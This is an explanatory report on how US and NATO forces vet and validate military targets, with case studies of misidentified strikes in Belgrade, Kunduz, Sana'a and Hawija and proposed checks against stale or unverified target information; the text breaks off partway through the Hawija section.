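# Unverified target information and AI recommendations in joint military operations

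## How a military target is meant to be checked

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to strike and match a weapon or other action to it. In the United States and other NATO countries, intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders do most of this work before any aircraft takes off. Every target depends on a factual claim, such as that a building holds a headquarters. The claim may be years old by the time of the strike, and it may have come from an ally or from software that combines data from many sensors and recommends what to hit. International law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the claim. If it is wrong, they can hit a place like the school in Minab, Iran, that a US strike destroyed on 28 February 2026.

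Two public documents set out how targets should be checked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which the Pentagon released under the Freedom of Information Act, covers US forces, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021) covers alliance operations. Both use a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, an analysis of which weapons would work, the commander's decision, the mission itself, and an assessment afterwards. The phases overlap in practice, and a target can go through the cycle more than once.

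### One warehouse, from first report to strike

In a hypothetical case, an analyst in 2019 sees satellite pictures of army trucks unloading crates at a warehouse on the edge of a port town, and lists the building in a database as an ammunition store. Two years later the army moves out and a flour merchant moves in, but nobody updates the record.

War now looks likely. A planner in the joint force's air component, which runs the air campaign, searches for ammunition stores and finds the warehouse. The planner makes a target nomination, a proposal to add a place, object or person to a list of things to strike. NATO asks for only five things at this stage: identification, location, function, significance and a description. Intelligence staff can send back a nomination that lacks one of them, but the warehouse nomination has all five, one of which is false.

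In the next step, target development, analysts open an electronic folder and record how the store fits the enemy's supply system, what the enemy would do without it, and exactly where a weapon should land. They can drop a target if it matters too little or the evidence is weak. They can also discover at this stage that the warehouse holds flour, but only if somebody orders a new picture and looks at it with an open mind. An analyst who just copies the 2019 description into the new folder will miss the error. Once the folder meets the required standard and passes the command's own quality control, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

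The next step is target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind the proposed target is accurate. In the US system, analysts from intelligence agencies outside the command give their view of what the building is for and flag anything that should worry the commander. They can object but cannot stop the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that vetting responses do not affect the commander's authority to engage and are meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear.

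Target validation is a separate review of whether striking the target serves the mission and complies with the law and the rules of engagement. A board does this review. In NATO, the task force commander chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff, and it can reject a target that falls outside the commander's guidance or that the lawyers consider protected.

The difference matters because a target can pass validation on the strength of a false record. The board works from the target folder. If the folder lists a building as an ammunition store, the board asks whether an ammunition store is a military objective, whether its loss would hurt the enemy, and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on one. It can correctly answer yes to all three even if the building is not an ammunition store, because only vetting checks what the building is. The distinction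 is somewhat less clear in NATO, whose definition of validation also covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources. A careful board could therefore ask how old the picture is, but it would depend on the intelligence staff for the answer.

Staff also check the target against the no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack. If the warehouse is on the list, staff should take it out of the process, at least until a higher authority has looked at it. But this check works only if somebody has already listed the building, and few people would think to list a flour store.

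Specialists then estimate the harm to nearby civilians, based on the weapon, its angle and timing, and the distance to houses and other non-military buildings. Their estimate can lead to a smaller weapon or a strike at night. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The false record can distort the estimate of harm too, because an analyst who believes the building is an ammunition store will consider the risk to people in the street outside but may not count the merchant's workers inside as civilians.

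The joint force commander receives a draft list of targets in order of priority and decides whether to approve, change or reject it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns at this point, especially if much time has passed since validation. This is sensible, but they count the time from the validation rather than from the date of the photograph.

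A target should be positively identified before an aircraft releases a weapon. NATO divides identification into location and function and calls for reasonable certainty about both. A crew can confirm the location well enough by checking the coordinates and the roof. The function of a closed building is harder to confirm because, from above, a building that stores flour looks much like one that stores shells. If the crew see something that does not fit the identification, such as a line of customers at the door, they should cancel or suspend the attack.

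After the strike, analysts carry out the battle damage assessment, a staged review of what the weapon hit and with what effect. They first assess physical damage, such as a missing roof, then whether the site can still function, and finally the effect on the wider enemy system. They can still miss the mistake. An analyst working from the old folder will report an ammunition store destroyed, although the lack of a secondary explosion should raise doubts about whether it held ammunition. NATO wants the assessment to include a way of tracking civilian casualties, which is probably the most likely way for the flour merchant to enter the record.

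### Why vetting is optional

Vetting is therefore the step best suited to finding the error, but US doctrine lets a commander skip it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed a version of the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and has not made public. Their account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, describes vetting as an "optional process" that the commander may start once the target list exists.

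The 2018 edition also uses the word and gives reasons for it. The joint force commander asks for vetting when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may be in both military and civilian use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies and draw analysts away from the targets that need them most. But elsewhere in the same publication they write that deliberate targeting produces targets that are "properly vetted and validated", so a reader could conclude either that only some targets are vetted or that vetting is a standard part of deliberate targeting.

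Limited capacity is a fair reason to vet only some targets. A large campaign has thousands, and an hour spent confirming that an airfield is still an airfield can't be spent checking a doubtful building in a town. But somebody has to suspect a target before sending it for vetting, and a wrong record does not necessarily look doubtful. The warehouse's record has a picture, a clear description and no dissenting note, so it seems not to need vetting. The age of the last picture would be a cruder test than a commander's judgement, but it would have caught this case.

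Vetting may be common even though it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting for attacks planned for the first day of a new campaign. That is one person's evidence of a professional norm, and a norm is easier to drop under pressure than a rule. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights a warning, printed in bold in the Joint Chiefs' 230-page manual on target development, that a lack of diligence can in extreme cases have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

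### When there is no time

Everything so far belongs to deliberate targeting, in which staffs know of a target in advance and plan an attack on it, either at a fixed hour or on call. In dynamic targeting, the force finds or approves a target too late for the planned cycle and strikes it within minutes or hours. Some of these targets are already on a list but have no attack assigned to them, while others are unexpected.

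US forces follow six steps for targets found too late for the deliberate targeting process: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone operator sees trucks pull up at a warehouse. In the find step, the staff decide whether to treat this as a target to hit today, leave it for the deliberate process, discard it, or put it on the no-strike list. If they can't tell, they keep looking. In the fix step, they locate and identify the target. In the target step, they choose a weapon, check the restrictions, assess the risk and decide whether to strike.

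The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the same general standards of diligence apply to a dynamic target, but they accept that staffs may know it in less detail. They treat it as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Target development is shortened the most. The tasks they list for the six steps of dynamic targeting do not include vetting by outside agencies. Whoever holds the authority that day validates the target, instead of a board. Staffs must still check restrictions, risk and positive identification, but they have only minutes to do so. Outsiders cannot tell how many minutes or how many people are involved, because the detailed procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual that the US services share and whose distribution they restrict.

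A dynamic strike does not always rest on worse information. The drone operator sees the warehouse as it is today, which the validation board never did. The danger with a surprise target is that staff will interpret this fresh evidence too hastily. If the target is already on a list, they mainly confirm earlier decisions, and they may accept the 2019 record without rechecking it and let it influence how they interpret the noon trucks.

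Planned strikes can come fast as well. In a sworn declaration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the 2026 war against Iran opened with 2,000 munitions on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. The pace does not mean that anyone checked a target in three minutes, since *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the scale of the attack to data gathered over decades. But if one team needed half an hour to recheck each target just before the strike, about ten teams would have to work around the clock for four days. RUSI's researchers also heard a European general describe a wish to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would require more than sixty teams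 at any moment if each recheck took half an hour.

### Several countries, one list

In a coalition, the warehouse goes onto a shared list. Under NATO's procedure, nations and component commands submit candidates, the validation board validates them as targets, and the task force commander approves a single prioritized list and divides the targets among the components. A component does not necessarily attack the targets it nominated, so the crew over the port town may come from one country, the planner who proposed the warehouse from another, and the 2019 picture from a third.

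When NATO revised its doctrine in 2021, it removed the references to vetting on the ground that vetting is a national responsibility. The alliance does a similar check itself, which it calls quality control. Intelligence staff, coordinated from at least one level above the task force, assess the accuracy of the target intelligence and seek agreement among a wider circle of analysts on what the target is for. NATO includes this check in the normal process for deliberate targets and does not describe it as optional. Nations may also run their own quality control before they nominate a target.

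Each country keeps some control over what its own forces do. Coalition staffs have long used the name "red card holder" for the national officer at headquarters who can refuse a target on behalf of a government. The 2021 revision also dropped that name, but the role continues under what NATO calls the national approval authority. With legal, policy and targeting advisers from home, this officer applies the country's caveats (its standing limits on what its forces may do) and its ceiling for civilian harm, and refers anything above that ceiling to the capital. A refusal covers the country's own participation, because NATO links national review of a sensitive target to the use of that country's assets. A warehouse that one country declines may therefore pass to another country's aircraft.

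The red card is a real veto, but it mostly covers validation, the question of whether a country's forces may carry out an attack and whether the country wants them to. An officer with the same folder and the same old picture has no special way to discover the flour, so the home country would have to check the target itself.

Allies also disagree about how to treat an object whose use is in doubt. Suppose a new image of the warehouse shows unfamiliar trucks but doesn't reveal whether the building has a military use. NATO tells its staffs to presume that an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States recorded a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two boards could therefore reach different conclusions from the same image. Allies have even disagreed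 about when identification takes place. In a reservation to the doctrine's previous edition, NATO (2016), Italy maintained that forces acquire positive identification during the mission phase only in dynamic targeting. On that reading, a crew sent to strike the warehouse as a planned target would rely on an identification that someone else had made earlier.

### The database underneath

All these reviewers draw on stored records. For US forces, the authoritative store is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. It dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing entries by hand. According to the Los Angeles Times, the doctrine of April 2026 still treats MIDB as the baseline source on foreign installations and the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. Keeping both lists in one database makes the no-strike list a weaker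 check. It ought to catch a building that analysts have wrongly marked as military, but if both lists draw on the same neglected records, the error that put the building on the target list may well have kept it off the no-strike list.

The weakness was known by 2020, when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged MIDB "unable to meet current needs" in its report *Defense Intelligence*. The Defense Intelligence Agency had been developing a replacement since 2018, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is meant to take in many more kinds of data and automate part of the work. GAO found that the agency had not planned properly for continuous contact with the people who produce and use the intelligence, which might have exposed faults early, and recommended that it make such a plan. Six years on, both systems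 are running, the move to MARS is years behind schedule, and the authoritative targeting data is still in MIDB.

Updating old records takes a lot of work. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data on low-priority places, including Syria, was 10 or 20 years old. Some intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends at the time to update the system by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, analysts began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. A Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson, asked about MIDB's deficiencies and the delay to MARS, did not address them directly and said that the agency's analysts draw on all sources of intelligence.

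In the April 2026 revision, the Pentagon concedes part of the problem. Targeting takes place on many levels and in many locations at once, yet "no single interoperable solution has emerged or been established". Under an updated section, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a "key update", each regional command should issue guidance on reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for positive identification. Some targeting experts hope software will do more, such as automatically comparing target information with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. At least two of the systems in which analysts write remarks on imagery have historically had no connection to the authoritative database, people familiar with them told Bloomberg. An analyst could have noticed the flour merchant's trucks and promptly recorded them in one of those systems, and the warehouse would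 still be on the target list as an ammunition store.

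## Target information that arrives outside the vetting process

The flour warehouse went through the whole targeting cycle, and at several points somebody could have ordered a new picture of it. Other target information skips most of the cycle, or enters it in a form that reviewers do not think to question. It can come from an agency that does not normally pick targets, an informant on the telephone, an allied soldier near a radio, or a partner's headquarters that wants an immediate strike. Four strikes between 1999 and 2016 began in these ways. In each, the weapons landed where the crews aimed them, but the target had been misidentified.

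### A street address in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target, about 300 metres away, was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (CIA, 1999).

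The CIA normally advised the military on which kinds of target mattered and left the choice of individual buildings to others. In this case it proposed the target and assembled the nomination by itself, which Tenet called precedent-setting. It was the only target the agency picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The agency had no written guidelines for officers doing this work, and senior managers took little part in it.

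The officers had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates for a bomber. In mid-April they looked for the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997, but none showed the directorate. One officer then estimated its position using intersection and resection, techniques that the US military teaches for navigation on land, and the estimated position was that of the embassy. In an intersection, a soldier draws lines towards a distant object from two known points and marks where they cross. This gives an approximate position, which is good enough for finding a hill but, as Tenet admitted, should not be used to aim a bomb.

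The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The package therefore went on to the US European Command and the Joint Staff without a warning that the position was an estimate, and the reviewers there assumed it was accurate. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the government's mapping agency had put into a database. Tenet called this process circular. Such a comparison can catch a typing error, but it can't show that somebody has picked the wrong building.

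Staff also checked the coordinates against several databases to see whether an embassy, hospital or school stood nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy gave the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. US officials had visited the new building several times, and a 1997 intelligence report mentioned the correct address in passing, but nobody entered it in the databases. Satellite pictures showed no flags or seals on the building. Tenet said that the databases were built to catalogue targets, so embassies got little attention, and that managers cut database work first when money and staff ran short. The stale records in the US military's main target database in 2026 suggest that this practice continued after the apology.

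One intelligence officer came close to stopping the strike. He heard about the nomination by chance, since it had nothing to do with his job, and remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples and said so. That evening he found more evidence that he was right, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that the building was on the list for that night. He could not reach his first contact, and another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way.

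Accounts differ about what he said on that last call. The people in Europe believed he was saying that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same directorate. He did not know it was an embassy either. The one person with independent knowledge of the site had three days' notice, but he was outside the process and never reached the senior managers who might have intervened.

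Tenet promised to update critical databases faster, require US agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moves, and, in future wars, call other governments to ask where their buildings are. A call to Beijing alone would probably have prevented the bombing. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called the CIA's explanation "goofy" and noted that China would not accept the American apology. The magazine also reported, citing an official, that the agency had quickly withdrawn from targeting.

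### One informant, seven calls

The Belgrade nomination took weeks, but near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, a German colonel went from the first tip to the bombing in less than six hours, even though he repeatedly tried to check the information. *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2021) describes the events in detail.

On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, killed one of the drivers and got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. To make the tankers light enough to move, the insurgents got people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel. An informant told the base about the hijacking at around 8 p.m. A surveillance aircraft found the tankers on the sandbank at about 12.15 a.m., and its video showed vehicles and many people around them.

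The commander, whom the court calls Colonel K., wanted to know who the people were. A captain passed his questions to an interpreter, who put them to the informant by telephone. At about 12.30 the informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that there were no civilians. This description fitted the video.

At 12.48 a.m. the surveillance aircraft ran low on fuel and left. A German sergeant asked ISAF headquarters for a replacement and learned that he could have one only if the Germans declared "troops in contact", meaning that ISAF soldiers were in contact with insurgents. No ISAF soldiers were, but Colonel K. made the declaration anyway at about 1 a.m., and two US F-15s arrived ten minutes later. The pilots suggested flying low over the sandbank first to scatter the crowd, but he refused. He chose 500-pound bombs over the 2,000-pound bombs also under discussion,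 and the jets dropped two at 1.49 a.m.

The bombs killed Abdul Hanan's sons, who were twelve and eight, along with many others. The number of dead is still disputed. An Afghan government commission counted 99 and classed 30 of them as civilians, while the UN mission listed 109. Germany's federal prosecutor thought about 50 people had probably been killed or injured in all, although the German government paid the families of 91 dead.

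The prosecutor opened a criminal investigation of the colonel and a sergeant in March 2010 and closed it a month later. Rešlová's teaching case on the Red Cross's website, *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, reproduces his reasoning. The informant had been reliable a few days earlier, and the captain had called him at least seven times to confirm that only insurgents were there. The informant's reports matched the video, it was the middle of the night during Ramadan, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. In the prosecutor's view, the colonel therefore had no reason to expect civilians, and there had been no time for more reconnaissance.

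This shows that the colonel probably believed what he said he believed, but it is weaker evidence that the report was verified. All seven calls went to the same man, so if he was mistaken or lying at 12.30, he was likely to give the same answer at 1.30. The video was a separate source, but it confirmed only that the tankers were on the sandbank and that people were standing around them. It couldn't confirm that those people were fighters, which the strike depended on. The prosecutor himself noted that the pilots could not have told Taliban from villagers by their clothes.

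The F-15 crews were probably best placed to catch the error, and they could have made a low pass over the tankers. This would not have identified anyone, but it would have given the villagers a chance to run. The jets were overhead for nearly forty minutes, and the tankers could not go anywhere. The prosecutor argued that a warning might have defeated a legitimate purpose of the attack, which was to kill the Taliban fighters. If the purpose was mainly to deny them the fuel, a warning would have done little to hinder that. The case depends largely on which of these was the strike's purpose.

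Hanan argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had failed to investigate properly. In 2021 the court decided that the European Convention on Human Rights did require Germany to investigate, partly because Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops. It also found that the investigation had been good enough. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) called the second finding unconvincing. The complaint was about the investigation, so the judgment did not establish that the colonel had checked enough before he gave the order.

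### A walled compound with an arched gate

In late September 2015 the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz. US and Afghan special forces fought their way back in and held the provincial police chief's compound against repeated attacks. They had expected to stay for a day but were still there on 3 October, after almost four days with little rest. Early that morning a US AC-130, a gunship that circles its target and fires for long periods, destroyed the main building of a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) is heavily redacted, but it traces the target description almost sentence by sentence.

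Afghan special forces planned to clear a compound that night belonging to Afghanistan's intelligence service, which they said the Taliban had seized. They gave the US ground commander its coordinates and a description. The building was about 500 metres from the police compound, out of his sight. He passed the coordinates to the gunship through a controller, the soldier who talks to aircraft for the ground force. Neither man told the crew that he couldn't see the building.

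The coordinates were correct, according to the US investigators' public summary, quoted by the Utah public radio station KUER (2016). But the crew had moved away from the city to avoid a ground threat, and from that distance the sensor pointed at an open field. The sensor operator looked for a more likely target and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the objective. The controller asked the commander, who asked the Afghans, and about 15 seconds later the answer came back that it was. When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller replied that the Taliban controlled it and the men were therefore hostile.

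The gunship later moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. When the sensor operator entered the coordinates again, they led to a different compound, which was the real target. He thought it looked like a county prison, and he told the crew that he wanted to be sure before they declared anyone hostile. The crew was close to discovering the error, but the navigator told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which had been true only from the earlier position, and asked for a better description.

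The controller described an outer wall with several buildings inside and an arch-shaped gate, and when asked, he said the gate was on the north side. Many compounds in an Afghan city have an outer wall and several buildings. The crew settled on the hospital because it had a covered entrance on the north side; the intelligence compound's vehicle gate was on the south. A crew member later wrote that they had known with "100% certainty" that they were looking at the right place. They had the correct coordinates for the intelligence compound but relied on the vague spoken description, which fitted the hospital.

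Shortly before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the building to hit was the large T-shaped one in the middle of the compound. The controller, who could not see the building, confirmed the crew's description. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan criticised the navigator for repeatedly asking leading questions like this one that night. The investigators also say that the ground commander was relying on an Afghan description of a T-shaped building. When the report came out, Doctors Without Borders asked what the Afghan forces had actually described and how it matched the hospital. The published pages do not give a satisfactory answer.

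Any of several people could have caught the mistake by checking the no-strike list, which had included the hospital since October 2014. MSF sent the hospital's coordinates again on 29 September, as the fighting spread, and at least 35 people in the US and NATO commands received them by email. But the officers who planned the operation did not consult the list. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help the troops at the police compound, so its crew had no briefing and no charts showing protected sites. Its headquarters emailed the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed before the message arrived. Nobody at headquarters checked that the crew had received it, and nobody read it to them over the radio. From 1 a.m. until one minute before they opened fire, the crew were the only people who knew the coordinates of the building they were watching.

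The gunship's crew fired 211 rounds between 2.08 and 2.38. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the number of dead to 42, which the US military had not independently verified when CENTCOM issued its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The investigation found that everyone involved believed the gunship was attacking the Taliban-held compound. It also found that the ground commander had broken the mission's guidance by declaring people hostile on the word of his partners, and that neither he nor the aircraft commander had distinguished fighters from civilians.

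### A gathering in Sana'a

In Kunduz, the Afghan description at least passed through an American commander before it reached the aircraft. In Sana'a, the capital of Yemen, an air operations centre received a partner's report and ordered the strike without asking its superiors. On 8 October 2016, aircraft of the Saudi-led coalition, which was fighting the Houthi movement on behalf of Yemen's recognised government, bombed a hall full of mourners. The funeral was for the father of Jalal al-Rawishan, interior minister in the rival administration that the Houthis backed. The UN first estimated that the strike had killed more than 140 people and injured over 500.

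The coalition's own Joint Incidents Assessment Team reported a week later. It found that a party affiliated with the Yemeni general staff had wrongly said that armed Houthi leaders were meeting at the hall, and had insisted on an immediate strike. The coalition's air operations centre in Yemen directed an aircraft already on a close air support mission to attack the hall. The centre did this without approval from the coalition's command and without the precautions the command required to make sure a site was not civilian. The team recommended action against those responsible, compensation for the families and a review of how the coalition applied its rules of engagement.

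The tip may have been partly true, because officials aligned with the Houthis did attend, but it left out that the gathering was a funeral. A funeral for a minister's father, with hundreds of guests, is hard to keep secret, and a duty officer at the coalition's command who asked why these leaders were meeting would have had a good chance of finding out. The assessment team paid little attention to the pilots' part in the attack and mostly blamed the Yemeni source and the operations centre. The coalition had appointed the team, so it is sensible to treat its allocation of blame with some caution.

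The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, which reports to the Security Council, found that a second bomb hit the hall three to eight minutes after the first and almost certainly harmed people who were already wounded and those who had come to help them. The panel concluded that the coalition had violated its legal obligations towards the wounded. A false tip can explain the first bomb but is a much poorer explanation for the second, because the hall was visibly on fire by then.

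### How a claim of self-defence shortens the review

Three of these four strikes used a procedure designed for soldiers in danger. Troops who face a hostile act, or clear signs that one is coming, may respond at once. The commander on the spot can call in aircraft without sending the target to a board, because the troops could be dead before the board met. But the review then covers only whether there is a threat, and that judgment usually comes from the person who wants the strike.

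ISAF headquarters had a rule that reserved air power for troops in contact with the enemy. Near Kunduz in 2009, the colonel got aircraft by claiming such contact, though the claim had no effect on the quality of the information about the tankers. The German prosecutor later treated any breach of ISAF's internal rules as irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful. On that view, a false claim of contact would not make an attack illegal, but it would remove a safeguard that might have prevented it.

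The claim mattered even more in 2015. US troops in Afghanistan could also defend their Afghan partners, and the ground commander said he had done so. He heard automatic gunfire to the west and believed that the Afghan convoy was pinned down on its way to the target. The Afghans with him relayed a request to "strike now". The convoy was at the north end of the airfield, about nine kilometres from the target, and nobody was shooting at it. The gunship's crew knew the convoy's location because they had been tracking it at the commander's request. They asked which rules of engagement applied, and the controller answered self-defence.

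U.S. Forces-Afghanistan concluded that the commander could not reasonably have believed in the threat, and that his own messages indicated another purpose. Earlier in the night, the controller had asked the crew to "soften the target" for the Afghan force and spoken of destroying anything that might get in its way. This was preparation for an assault, which needed a different authority. The commander maintained that his main concern had always been the safety of American and Afghan troops. He may have been sincere but mistaken. He had been fighting for days, and the investigators found that he was unsure which authorities he was operating under that night. His force had called in 13 of the 22 air strikes around the city between 29 September and the evening of 2 October as self-defence, so by then claiming self-defence must have been the routine way to get an air strike.

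Extending self-defence to partners creates a further difficulty because the same partner may report both the danger and the target. The commander received the coordinates, the description and the report of danger from Afghan forces. A partner's report of danger is not a reason to trust the target information it supplies.

In December 2021 The New York Times described what looks like the same habit on a much larger scale in Talon Anvil, a secret US strike cell. Between 2014 and 2019 the cell launched tens of thousands of bombs and missiles against the Islamic State in Syria. Former members told the paper that the cell avoided slower approval rules by describing nearly every strike as self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. A Times report the month before cited an Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes and said that by late 2018 the cell's parent task force was calling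 about 80 per cent of them self-defence.

Most of these people spoke anonymously about classified work, and outsiders can't check the figure. A high share would not prove abuse, because US special forces in Syria worked beside allied fighters who were often under attack. The testimony about targets far from any fighting is more damaging. If it is accurate, the exception had become routine, and very few planned strikes went through the reviews they were supposed to get.

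### What can survive the haste

There is still a good case for fast channels, and the events before the hospital strike support it. On the afternoon of 2 October, the troops in the police compound faced a coordinated attack from two directions. The aircraft supporting them used up all its ammunition, so the gunship took off early. The troops could not have waited for intelligence agencies to comment on a target folder. Moving targets raise a similar problem. In 2009, German intelligence had warned of a planned attack on the base with vehicles full of explosives. If the two tankers had been driving towards the gate, a decision within minutes on one man's word might have been the right one.

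But the tankers were stuck, and the other three targets were buildings that nobody was firing from. The gunship's crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before attacking it. In both Kunduz cases, the attackers had enough time to check and spent much of it going back to the source that had told them about the target.

Well-known disasters are a poor sample of fast strikes, because a strike that saves a patrol rarely leads to a public inquiry. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often the fast channel fails. They are more useful for showing which checks were still possible at the time, some of which are very quick.

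The easiest check is to read out the coordinates of whatever the sensor is looking at to somebody with a map. In 2015 the aircrew that attacked the hospital in Kunduz sent the coordinates less than a minute before opening fire, and nobody acknowledged the message or plotted them. When a headquarters officer compared the position with the map, at about 2.33 a.m., he could tell his colleagues that the aircraft was hitting the hospital. The same comparison an hour earlier would very likely have prevented the attack. The check should include the no-strike list, by voice if the data link is down. The list would not have prevented the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because it had the wrong location for the embassy. A nomination should therefore also state plainly how somebody worked out the target's location.

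The person asking for the strike should also say who can see the target. The controller in Kunduz used a phrase about what the crew's sensor was on "right now", which gave the crew the impression that he was watching their video when he wasn't. He could have quickly told them, "Nobody here can see it, and the description is from the Afghans." When the crew need a description, they should get it before they offer their own, so that the answer includes information that didn't come from them.

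When someone requests a strike in self-defence, the crew or headquarters can ask where the threatened troops are. That question had no good answer on the sandbank or at the funeral hall, and at the hospital the crew could already see the convoy on their screen. If troops are under fire, answering takes one sentence and almost no effort. If they aren't, the strike should go through the slower process.

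Somebody also needs the authority to stop an attack when someone raises a serious doubt. MSF staff began telephoning at 2.19 to say that their hospital was under fire. The special operations headquarters asked the crew for their coordinates and whether they were having any effect on a compound to the south, but it did not tell them to stop, and the firing went on for another 19 minutes. In 1999 the CIA officer's last call to Naples led to a discussion of what kind of building it was while the bomber flew on. Pausing by default would occasionally let a real target escape. That can be unacceptable where friendly troops are in danger, but there were none near the embassy.

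The US commands in Afghanistan adopted some of this quickly. By the end of October 2015 they had added the no-strike list to their process for planning operations. The commanding general also called for a written targeting procedure that included how to use the list, and for backup communications in case the main systems failed. These measures protect places already on a list. The villagers on the sandbank were not on any list, and the colonel could have learned about them only from a second observer or from the low pass he turned down.

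## Relying on a partner's intelligence without checking it

In Sana'a an operations centre accepted a partner's information without checking it and skipped the coalition's approval process. A target can also pass every step of that process without an independent check, because everyone involved can believe in good faith that somebody else has checked. Suppose a large ally's analysts report that the warehouse in the port town holds ammunition, and a small ally's aircraft will bomb it. The coalition's board assumes that the large ally's agencies have examined the building closely. The small ally's red card holder, who can refuse a target on the government's behalf, assumes that the board has done so and asks only whether national rules allow the strike. The analysts may have had doubts, but they expected the board to look for more evidence before the strike.

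### Why partners do not check

Intelligence services usually share reports under originator control, which means the service that produced a report decides who may see it, how much they may see and what they may use it for. The recipient needs permission to pass it on. These limits help protect sources. If a dock worker told the large ally about the crates, a hint about the source could get that person killed. The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), a letter to parliament about an air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija, says that every country, including the Netherlands, keeps its sources and methods secret, so allies never see all of each other's intelligence.

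The small ally receives a summary from which the large ally has removed whatever might identify the source, which is often what a checker needs most. "A dock worker saw crates in 2019 but did not see inside them" may become "the building stores ammunition". The summary no longer includes the information's provenance, meaning where it came from, when, and what people have done to it since. An analyst can't tell whether the claim came from one person or five, or whether anyone has looked at the building recently.

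A country with its own satellites, drones and analysts could check a partner's intelligence by taking a new picture. Smaller partners often have no satellite or drone to use, or none in the right place. The Dutch cabinet says that the Netherlands could never collect as much intelligence by itself as the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It considers some dependence on them unavoidable.

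Refusing a target is also politically difficult, though this is hard to document because the effect is that officers don't refuse. A small country joins a coalition partly to show that it is a dependable ally. An officer who holds up a strike has to explain why to the country that supplied the intelligence, and often the best reason available is that the summary seems thin. The red card made it easier to say nothing, because a strike went ahead unless somebody objected.

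### The bomb factory in Hawija

The Netherlands joined the US-led air campaign against Islamic State in a hurry. Dutch F-16s arrived in the region about a month after President Obama called for a coalition in September 2014. The government sent six aircraft and up to 250 people to Jordan, but it did not fill every post in the coalition's targeting process that mattered to the Netherlands.

In December 2014 the coalition began work on targeting a factory in Hawija where Islamic State built car bombs. Late in the evening of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s took off to destroy it. They attacked around midnight and set off the explosives stored there. This secondary explosion wrecked buildings far outside the area that planners had expected to damage.

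The coalition and the Dutch knew that the site held explosives and that a secondary explosion was possible, but they did not know how much explosive was there. An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 after more than four years of work. It concluded that the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives, and that at least 70 civilians died as a result. NL Times reported that the Dutch military had known about the large quantity, but the cabinet quotes the commission's main conclusion that it went unnoticed.

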